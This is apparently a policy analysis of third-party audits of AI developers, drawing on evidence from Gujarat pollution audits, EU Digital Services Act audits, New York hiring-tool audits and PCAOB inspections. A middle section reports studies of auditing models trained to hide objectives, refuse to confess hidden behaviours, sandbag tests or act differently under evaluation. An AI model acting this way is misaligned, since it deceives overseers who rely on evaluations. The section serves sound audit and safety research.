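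More audit requirements may be introduced before the standards are ready. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, called the California laws a first step and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" (MLex, 2026). Illinois auditors could reduce the harm from the delay in standards by publishing their criteria in full, so that later auditors can copy or criticize them.

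If each state develops its own standards, a developer that sells the same model everywhere may have to pay for several audits of the same controls. SB 813 requires California's agency, where practicable, to align its criteria with existing audit standards and accept reports prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. But California can't make Illinois or the European Union accept reports prepared for California.

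### Whether an audit could protect the company from the public

Audits could also end up mainly helping developers defend themselves. Early versions of SB 813 would have given developers a defense against some injury lawsuits if an approved organization had certified their models. An auditor's mistake could then leave an injured person without compensation. The defense would also encourage developers to look for the most lenient organization.

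The final law removed most of this protection. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. Developers also can't be held liable solely because they failed to meet such a standard.

A favorable audit report could mislead a jury. If someone used a model to attack a hospital's computers, the developer could show the jury a report that it had "substantially complied" with its safety duties. Jurors might reasonably take this to mean that the developer's safeguards were good, even if the auditor had checked only that a committee reviewed them. Auditors can reduce this risk by stating, next to the conclusion, that they did not assess whether the safeguards would stop an attacker.

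## Experiments on auditors and on the evidence they use

Rules on auditors' independence are based on the assumption that auditors who depend on a client for work will be lenient with it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the strongest test of that assumption, a two-year randomized trial run with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat.

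### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times, measures the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. As safeguards, the rules already required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors had presumably not taken all the readings they reported.

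The trial covered 473 plants in two industrial regions, and 240 of the plants kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

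Near the end, the colleges also visited a sample of plants under the old system. They found 59 percent of these plants over the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while auditors had reported only 7 percent over it. Auditors had reported 73 percent of the plants as just under the limit, but the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit under the old system, compared with about 5 percent under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the trial.

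About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is consistent with how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. A few extreme readings also contributed to the average reduction, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings.

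Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but every auditor in the new system started receiving it at the same time.

### What Illinois could copy

Developers in Illinois choose and pay their auditors, as plants in Gujarat did. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may still want the client's business next year. Registration and limits on auditors' workloads may not be enough either, since Gujarat had both when auditors were inventing readings.

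Illinois could pool developers' audit fees and have a state agency assign the auditors. Random assignment would prevent developers from choosing a lenient firm, even if only three firms were qualified. Yearly reassignment would waste a lot of time, though, because each new auditor would have to learn how the developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where getting to know a client takes a lot of work.

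Re-checks would need more adaptation. If each reading has a 20 percent chance of a re-check, the colleges have an 89 percent chance of repeating at least one of an auditor's ten falsified readings. But an auditor who misreports a single release review, perhaps the most important of the year, would have an 80 percent chance of avoiding a re-check. A second team should therefore re-check the review of every release that came near one of the framework's danger thresholds, and a sample of the others.

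The colleges could also measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. A second audit team could likewise check whether a review took place before a release, but it has no instrument for measuring whether the safeguards were adequate. If the two teams disagreed about adequacy, the state couldn't assume that the first team had been dishonest, and paying auditors to match the second team would reward them for guessing its opinion.

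The Gujarat trial's effect on emissions is the result least certain to carry over to foundation models. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions when accurate reports made severe punishment likely. An Illinois developer, by contrast, can keep selling its model after an unfavorable audit, and the maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. More accurate reports might still embarrass a developer into changing, but the trial did not test whether embarrassment has that effect.

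### Language models that write audit reports

An honest auditor can still misread evidence, and one with thousands of pages to read may use a language model for help. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested whether such a model detects when its evidence is irrelevant. Yoo gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, 60 passages from AI laws and policies. For each passage, the model generated a report on the duties and risks and cited its evidence.

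Yoo kept the passages and instructions the same and tested ten versions of the other evidence. One version added notes and quotations drawn from the passage. Another added "white-box" evidence, meaning records of the activity inside a second small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. These records included labels for the concepts that seemed to be active, such as "transparency". A third version combined the notes with the white-box evidence. A fourth supplied white-box evidence from a different passage, without telling the report writer. The other six versions were the passage alone and the passage with each of five kinds of internal record.

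Five people reviewed the 240 reports from the four main conditions and scored them from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better, except in the last column.

| Evidence added to the passage | Correct | Tied to the passage | Useful | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| White-box evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
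| White-box evidence from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

In the wrong-case reports, the model cited almost as much evidence as in those with the right white-box evidence, an average of 9.65 items against 10.13. It cited 96 percent of the concept labels available to it, compared with 93 percent when the labels belonged to the right passage, so it seems to have done little or no checking for relevance. The conclusions were still largely correct in 39 of the 60 wrong-case reports, because the model could read the passage itself. Only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. A supervisor who checked only whether the conclusions sounded right would have approved many of these reports.

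Yoo tested one small model as the report writer and no human auditors, and a stronger model might do better. The passage also contained the answer, whereas an auditor investigating a model's hidden abilities might have little besides internal evidence. The combined package did best on usefulness, but it contained about seven times as many items as the notes alone, so its advantage may come from the number of items.

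Audit firms could run the same test on their own tools. Before using a language model on nine release files, an auditor could put one model's risk assessment into another model's file and check whether the tool flags the mismatch. If it doesn't, a person should match every citation to its source.

*The Stability Trap* (2026) examined language models that judge whether an AI system followed its instructions. The models gave stable verdicts from run to run but often invented evidence to support a verdict of "compliant", so running such a tool several times would not be enough to show that its verdicts are sound. The paper recommends leaving objective checks, such as whether a particular phrase appears in a text, to ordinary code.

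### Checks that a computer can run

In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) turned parts of the EU AI Act into 43 automatic pass-or-fail checks and tested them on two business systems that an expert team also audited by hand. One was a chatbot that gave advice in a regulated field and counted as high-risk under the Act. The other wrote marketing text and fell under lighter rules. The checks reproduced all eight of the manual audit's findings on the chatbot and all four on the marketing system.

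The chatbot's manual audit took 72 hours. With the automatic checks, it took 18, or 75 percent less, and people spent 14 of those hours reviewing the failures that the checks had flagged. Only four hours remain, so the 18 hours can't include writing 43 checks. Paul and Nandy give no equivalent figure for the marketing system.

One check compared a hash of a chatbot's document library with the hash recorded at its last risk assessment. The company had been rebuilding the library every week without a new assessment, and over six weeks the chatbot's rate of invented answers rose from 3.2 to 7.1 percent. An AI developer could use the same method to detect whether a safety filter has changed since the release review.

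Other checks needed a number that the law does not supply. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, for example, so Paul and Nandy calculate the required pass rate as

required rate = max(floor, claimed rate − allowed drop)

If a provider claims that its system resists 96 percent of attacks, and the allowed drop is 4 points and the floor is 90 percent, the system must resist at least 92 percent. The program records all three numbers so that an assessor can dispute them. But a provider that claims 91 percent would need to reach only 90, so providers benefit from claiming less unless the floor is high.

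A recorded number can also depend on an unstated choice of method. The chatbot's owners reviewed 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, and the program classified this sample as far too small to detect a 5 percent deviation in quality with 95 percent confidence. The usual audit formula for yes-or-no failures requires only 59. The program was probably measuring a different kind of deviation, and an auditor would need to know which kind before reporting a failure.

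These results don't transfer directly to the duties of foundation model developers, because the checks mostly concern a finished system in a particular use. For the underlying foundation model, they mainly confirm that its developer has published a summary of the training data. They also leave out organizational duties such as quality management, which are closer to the release review.

Both systems had real problems, so the comparison could not show how often the checks would report a problem in a sound system. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, included sound models. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. GPT-6 Astra, which could see only the models' predictions, audited all 32 three times. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits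 of the flawed copies, but it also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of the sound models.

Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60 percent of these failed a test they had fixed in advance. Most of the failures described something real but small, while 15 percent of the 1,089 described something the researchers could not find in the model. A short program written to look for the three kinds of flaw found all 24 flaws. The instructions to GPT-6 Astra named the same three kinds, so the experiment doesn't show what GPT-6 Astra would find without being told what to look for. The stroke models also had just 25 inputs each, which makes them far easier to explore than a model that accepts any text.

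### Whether experts agree on compliance

Paul and Nandy compared their checks with one manual audit, but another audit team might have reached different findings. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), Marino, Hunter and colleagues had legal experts judge 120 short descriptions of fictional AI systems against articles of the EU AI Act. Three experts read each description and rated the probability of compliance from 1 to 5. Their agreement was 0.651, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They disagreed most about the risk management of a credit-scoring system, which one expert rated 1 and the other two rated 5.

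Two of the six experts accounted for much of the disagreement because one was consistently harsh and the other lenient. Without them, agreement rose to 0.786.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of ten language models, came within one point of the experts' median rating on 113 of the 120 descriptions. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for a typical expert on this task, but its ratings are not necessarily correct, since the experts disagreed with each other. Another model, o3 mini, was more lenient than the median on 54 percent of the descriptions and harsher on fewer than 2 percent. Marino and colleagues used a language model to write the descriptions, and the judges saw only documents. Auditors of a real developer could resolve some disagreements by interviewing staff or inspecting logs, but the extra evidence could also lead to new disagreements.

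### What auditors find with more access

A developer may give its auditor only documents, or documents and access to the model. Researchers test the value of access by training a model to hide something and asking others to find it. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, human teams investigated a model trained to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was rewarded. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective.

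A human team can't repeat an investigation once it knows the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead and built 56 models for it to examine. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to confess it. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers added one tool at a time. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

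| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Records of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Control over the format of the input, such as writing the start of the model's answer | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same control, with another model writing many varied inputs | 51.6–58.0% |

Access to the model's internals helped with some of the easier models but made the agent slightly less successful, on average, with those trained more strongly against confessing. The best tools worked from outside the model but needed control over the raw input. An ordinary chat window doesn't provide this control, so an auditor should ask for it explicitly. Even when the agent had a tool for making the model continue raw text, it didn't use the tool at all in two-thirds of its runs.

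Extra material sometimes distracted the agent. After reading records of earlier tests, it asked the model roughly a third as many questions and often pursued suspicions raised by the records. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) also found that giving another automated auditor a codebase sometimes reduced how much of the target behavior it drew out, and that transcripts of the model's past behavior brought no convincing benefit. Human auditors may handle such material better, but an auditor using an AI agent should run it both with and without the extra material.

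These success rates also limit what an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. If an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden behavior, and the search would find such a behavior 58 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm, then finding nothing lowers the chance to 4.5 percent. On the hardest models in *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 22 percent, and at that rate finding nothing would lower the chance only to 8 percent. The auditor would not know which rate applied. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may do better. But the scoring was more lenient than a real audit could be, since an auditor could not reasonably publish ten accusations in the hope that one was true.

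*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human auditors could identify models that sandbag, meaning that they conceal their abilities during tests. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team spent 160 working hours trying to identify which ones did. The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly accused all three honest ones. With permission to train the models further and another 80 hours, they classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

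The extra training revealed abilities that the sandbagging models had concealed, but it was a poor way to identify those models because it sometimes improved honest ones too. For a release review, the model's full ability matters more than whether it was hiding anything, so an auditor could ask whether the developer's testers had tried such training before they reported a low score. Because Taylor and colleagues studied only one team of auditors, with models built deliberately to deceive that team, their result doesn't give a general error rate. They also note that frontier models can recognize when someone is evaluating them and behave differently, so a good test result is only weak evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use.

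### The links that remain untested

No published experiment appears to have asked auditors to judge an AI developer against its own safety framework. We therefore don't know how often two competent teams, given the same framework and release files, would agree that the developer had "substantially complied". *AIReg-Bench* comes closest, but its experts judged short documents against a law. Researchers could give several audit firms an invented developer's records for nine releases, with a missing review in one file, an outdated risk assessment in another and nothing wrong in the rest. They could then count the missed failures, false alarms and disagreements about which deviations were material.

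Whether compliance makes models safer is also untested. Auditors might correctly find that a committee held every review on time, but nobody has measured whether models that pass such reviews are harder to misuse than models that skip them. Researchers could start by having outside specialists attack the safeguards of both kinds of model without knowing which had passed. A difference would not prove that the reviews caused it, because companies that hold careful reviews may also build better safeguards for other reasons.

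It is also unclear whether audits would change what AI developers do. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes tamper-evident records of how companies train and use models, but leaves whether the availability of audits changes behavior to future research. A trial like Gujarat's needs hundreds of companies, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. But a developer that makes 400 changes to its safeguards each year could randomly select half of them for an outside check, tell its engineers in advance which ones, and compare how carefully the engineers tested each half.

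## What the records of existing compulsory audits show

Legislators have already ordered audits of online platforms, hiring software and company accounts. The records of these audits show what auditors and companies did when a law left something unspecified, and how often the auditors' own work was faulty. They can't show how an auditor would judge an AI developer.

The closest parallel to the Illinois audit is in the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year (Article 34), take measures to reduce them (Article 35) and pay for an independent audit of their compliance (Article 37). These risks include the spread of illegal content and threats to elections, public health and children. The Illinois Act covers catastrophes instead, but under both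 laws the company assesses its own risks, chooses its own safeguards and hires its own auditor.

### The European rules for auditors

The EU gave these auditors much more instruction than Illinois has given its own. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires reasonable assurance for every conclusion. Before starting work, auditors must set criteria and a materiality threshold for each duty. Their report must describe both, and any later changes to the method. They may express the threshold in words or numbers, but the Commission defines it only as the point beyond which deviations or misstatements would reasonably affect the auditor's conclusions, so auditors must decide where that point is.

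Auditors must test the company's internal controls and analyze its compliance with every duty. They have to test the service itself, including its algorithms, only where they have "reasonable doubts" or consider a test necessary. If they use a sample, they must justify its size and how they chose it. The company must give them access to data, staff, premises, computer systems and testing environments. A platform would therefore find it harder than an Illinois developer to argue that its auditor is entitled only to documents.

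The auditor's conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments or negative. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the platform negative. Illinois auditors have no such rule for deciding whether a developer "substantially complied".

The European rules also call for adequacy findings, because auditors must analyze whether a platform's safeguards are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". However, auditors base their criteria on benchmarks that the platform supplies. If a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has reservations about it, the auditor should conclude "positive with comments" under the Commission's guidance. Suppose a platform promises to answer complaints within ten days and does so, but the auditor thinks three days would be reasonable. The auditor could pass the platform and mention the three days in a comment.

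### Two rounds of platform audits

Auditors reported on 19 services in 2024 and 23 in 2025. KPMG, itself one of the audit firms, compares the results in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG's percentages for 2024 correspond to 16 negative overall opinions, one positive opinion with comments, for Wikipedia, and two reports without an overall opinion. In 2025, 19 services received a negative opinion and Snapchat a positive one with comments. Only Stripchat, an adult video site, received an entirely positive opinion. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

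The conclusions on individual duties were much better than the overall opinions. In 2025, 79 percent were positive, 15 percent positive with comments and 6 percent negative, compared with 72, 17 and 11 percent the year before. These figures leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. If a platform had 50 duties and an independent 6 percent chance of failing each one, it would have a 95 percent chance of failing at least one and therefore receiving a negative overall opinion. Because almost every company receives a negative overall opinion, it doesn't help the public tell careless companies from careful ones.

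KPMG's figures for four duties in the 2025 reports show that auditors were stricter about some kinds of duty than others.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment (Article 34(3)) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
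| Tell people who reported content what the platform decided and how to appeal (Article 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

An auditor can test the duty to reply to user reports by sampling reports and checking whether a complete reply went out on time. Many platforms failed this test. No comparable test exists for the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. For those duties, auditors mostly either passed the platform, often with comments, or gave no conclusion. KPMG attributes the many comments to the broad and subjective interpretation of Articles 34 and 35, and says auditors need more guidance.

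Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*, reviewed all 19 of the 2024 reports and found that auditors dealt with the vague duties mostly by checking procedures. For example, a platform must assess risks before launching a feature that is likely to have a "critical impact" on them. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when an assessment is needed. They would have had to decide what "critical impact" means to report that a particular feature should have been assessed. An Illinois auditor would face the same choice between checking procedures and interpreting the term when a developer may have used an unreleased model "extensively".

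In 2024, auditors gave negative conclusions on 13 to 25 percent of the duties covering recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see. In 2025, they gave none. The change is hard to interpret because platforms may have improved their systems or learned which documents their auditors wanted. Even in 2025, KPMG found no platform whose controls over its recommender system were mature enough for an auditor to rely on them alone.

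Some of the changes may also come from how KPMG counted. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of them. Its auditor gave one conclusion per article of the DSA, and KPMG applied that conclusion to every duty in the article, so a single failure could count several times.

Outside reviewers saw less progress than the auditors did. *From First to Second Iteration*, a study by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive change in how the 2025 risk reports dealt with elections and public debate. This finding concerns only one kind of systemic risk, so it doesn't contradict KPMG's figures, but it is a reason not to treat better audit results as evidence of lower risk.

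### Undefined duties and the auditors' defense

Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), argues that auditors avoided interpreting the law. EY's audit report on Facebook mostly copied the text of the DSA and added definitions by Meta, Facebook's owner, where it should have explained the audit criteria. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Meta defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. It defined posting illegal content "frequently" as committing at least seven violations in a year, for which the penalty was a 24-hour block. Holznagel found no case where EY called one of Meta's definitions insufficient.

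The reports at least disclosed some of the definitions, which let Holznagel object that seven violations is a surprisingly lenient threshold. The DSA also requires the largest platforms to offer recommendations that don't depend on profiling the user, and campaigners had complained that Facebook's setting for this did not last. EY's report did not mention this problem, which a stricter interpretation might have revealed.

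Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors tested the same three duties at four platforms in the 2024 round.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Confirmed that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the settings worked for the whole year |
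| Show no ads based on profiling to users known "with reasonable certainty" to be minors | Reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, which the Commission was investigating |
| Target no ads by sensitive data such as health or religion | Found that advertisers could not select such categories | Relied on contracts that made advertisers responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocked ads containing forbidden keywords |

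EY used a stronger test of recommendation settings at YouTube than at Facebook, though the duty was the same. Solarova and colleagues also found that KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted the limits of its evidence, while EY gave YouTube positive conclusions on claims it didn't support with statistics. If that pattern is general, auditors who want to keep their clients have a reason to be vague about what they could not check.

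Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may contain the missing figures. They also recommended their own method, in which the auditor creates simulated users and observes how the platform treats them. To test the duty on minors, the auditor could make some accounts behave like 14-year-olds and others like adults, then compare the ads they receive. Such tests can reveal errors in the platform's own account of its system. In one study that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok labeled 34 percent of the videos it showed to certain accounts "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

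Auditors can partly defend their choice of criteria. The Commission's rules tell them to base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks, so a firm that does this can reasonably argue that it followed instructions. Holznagel replies that the benchmarks can be used to measure compliance but can't replace the law's meaning, because the DSA requires auditors to assess compliance with the DSA itself. Holznagel's reading fits the purpose of the audit better, but the Commission could have made this requirement much clearer.

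The auditors' other defense is to give no conclusion on duties that the Commission is already investigating. EY did this for 14 of Facebook's duties and KPMG for six of TikTok's. According to Albert, the European Contact Group, an association of large audit firms, recommended this in a position paper, arguing that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them.

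This defense is weaker. The Commission's rules allow auditors to explain why they couldn't reach a conclusion, but they also treat outside warnings as a reason to gather more evidence, and EY stated that Meta had cooperated fully. An auditor with access to the company's data, staff and systems should usually be able to report what that evidence shows, and add that a regulator may know more.

### Comparing the auditors with the Commission

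The missing conclusions make it hard to check the auditors' accuracy against the Commission's decisions. According to KPMG, the Commission had opened 15 investigations by January 2026 and concluded three, two with binding commitments from the company and one with a fine.

The Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million on December 5, 2025. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that the fine was for poor transparency about ads and for a verification badge that misled users. In X's second audit report, published days earlier, BDO had withheld judgment on the duties under investigation and gave no negative conclusion on any other duty. TikTok avoided a fine by promising, among other things, a better public library of its ads. KPMG's 2024 audit of TikTok had skipped the main duty on ad libraries. Neither audit report therefore contains a verdict on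 these duties to compare with the Commission's decisions.

BDO's overall opinion on X was nevertheless negative, which KPMG attributes to the number of open investigations. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave the same reason for not issuing an overall opinion. Two auditors therefore treated the same problem differently under the same rules, and BDO's approach is hard to reconcile with the Commission's rule that an overall opinion is negative when at least one conclusion is negative.

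X's auditor the year before, FTI Consulting, was more critical. It gave conclusions on duties under investigation and was the only firm in 2024 to report that a platform had failed in its duties on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of its data risks but did not produce it. The report published by X (2024) states that it omits duties for which FTI had too little evidence.

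X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO. Albert notes that AliExpress was the only other one of the original 19 services to change auditors. X may have had other reasons for the change, and when Albert wrote, the Commission had not yet decided whether X had broken its duties on systemic risk, so it was unclear whether FTI was right. But the example shows how easily a company that chooses its auditor can replace a critical one, and developers in Illinois will also choose their own auditors.

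### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took the opposite approach and specified exactly what an auditor must calculate. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions have needed an independent audit of each tool for bias, no more than a year old, and have had to post a summary online. For each group of candidates, the auditor calculates

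impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply, and the tool selects 300 of the men and 180 of the women. The selection rates are 30 and 22.5 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 22.5/30, or 0.75. If the tool scores applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity.

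An auditor with the right data can perform this audit with little more than a spreadsheet, and two auditors with the same data should get the same answer. But the ratio measures very little. A tool that picked candidates by tossing a coin would score close to 1. The calculation doesn't cover age or disability, so a tool could reject every candidate over 50 without affecting the result. The law also doesn't set a minimum ratio. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but this law allows an employer with a ratio of 0.5 to post it and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

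Employers can also easily avoid the audit, because they decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The city's rules define this narrowly: the tool's output must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer whose recruiters look at a tool's score next to each résumé can decide that the score isn't the most important factor, and need not tell anyone about the tool or the decision.

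For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, less than 5 percent, and the required notices to job applicants from 13. An employer that posted neither was not necessarily breaking the law, since it may have used no automated tool or decided that its tool was exempt. The students couldn't tell from outside whether an employer was exempt or ignoring the law. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have found a reason not to post them.

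DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff rechecked 32 companies that the city's consumer and worker protection department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem, and the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's article. The department had received two complaints in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, operators directed only three correctly.

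The small number of complaints isn't surprising, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

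The Illinois computing threshold is as precise as the impact ratio and leaves a similar gap, because developers count their own computing.

### Inspections of financial auditors

Auditors of listed American companies have detailed standards, long experience and a supervisor, the PCAOB, that checks their work. Every year the PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors examine a selection of each firm's audits and publish a report on the firm. Part I.A of each report covers the most serious findings, which are audits where the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

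The latest results for the six largest firms, published in August 2026, cover inspections in 2025 (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*).

| Firm | Audits inspected in 2025 | Seriously deficient | Share in 2025 | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 64 | 3 | 5% | 14% |
| EY | 64 | 3 | 5% | 28% |
| PwC | 64 | 6 | 9% | 16% |
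| KPMG | 64 | 8 | 13% | 20% |
| Grant Thornton | 27 | 9 | 33% | 48% |
| BDO USA | 29 | 10 | 34% | 60% |
| All six | 312 | 39 | 12.5% | 26% |

Smaller firms generally do worse. Accounting Today's *PCAOB sees improvements in largest audit firms* reports that 39 percent of inspected audits across all firms had serious deficiencies in 2024, down from 46 percent in 2023. Rates elsewhere are similar. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes a worldwide survey in which 35 percent of inspected audits had at least one finding.

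Audits of stockbrokers are more worrying for Illinois, because brokers' compliance reports are among the closest parallels to an AI developer's audit. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that PCAOB staff found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage audits they inspected in 2025, down from more than 75 percent the year before. Not all of these faults may be as serious as those in Part I.A, and Bloomberg's figures don't separate the compliance work from the audits of brokers' accounts.

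None of these figures gives the failure rate of an average audit, because inspectors mostly select audits they consider risky. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong, since an auditor who gathered too little evidence may have reached the right conclusion by luck. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, by the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, states that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to correct its published accounts. That is reassuring, although a company usually corrects its accounts only after someone has found the error.

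The most common deficiencies at BDO and Grant Thornton were in testing estimates and in testing the data or reports that the auditor's other tests relied on. At EY, the most common were in testing controls and in directly testing items such as revenue, income taxes and insurance reserves, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

Auditors of AI developers could easily make the same mistakes. They might, for example, rely on a list of releases that the developer's system produced and that is incomplete. If experienced accountants often fail to test a company's estimate of its losses properly, auditors with less guidance will probably find it harder to test an estimate of how often a safety filter fails.

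The inspection figures also depend on the inspectors. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives earlier deficiency rates for the four largest firms (the Big Four). Their combined rate rose from 12 percent in 2020 to 26 percent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. EY attributes its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

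CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the PCAOB's board or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed, which would be another explanation for the drop from 20 to 8 percent. The SEC oversees the PCAOB, and after the change of administration in 2025 it replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the PCAOB's budget. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14 to 17 percent. The article puts the odds that chance produced the drop at 1 in 14,000.

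The article admits that this is speculation, because the law keeps the PCAOB's deliberations secret. Its calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but inspectors don't choose audits at random, so they may have picked less risky ones in 2025. Outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from better audits.

### Whether more detailed rules would help

In all three systems, the audited company normally hires the auditor and influences what the auditor examines. Platforms supply their own benchmarks, employers decide whether the law covers their tools, and managers prepare the estimates in their companies' accounts. Researchers in Europe, the Comptroller's staff in New York and the PCAOB's inspectors in accounting found the problems with the audits by rechecking them. Illinois has not assigned anyone to recheck its audits, though Brundage and colleagues have proposed a supervisor for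 AI auditors modeled on the PCAOB.

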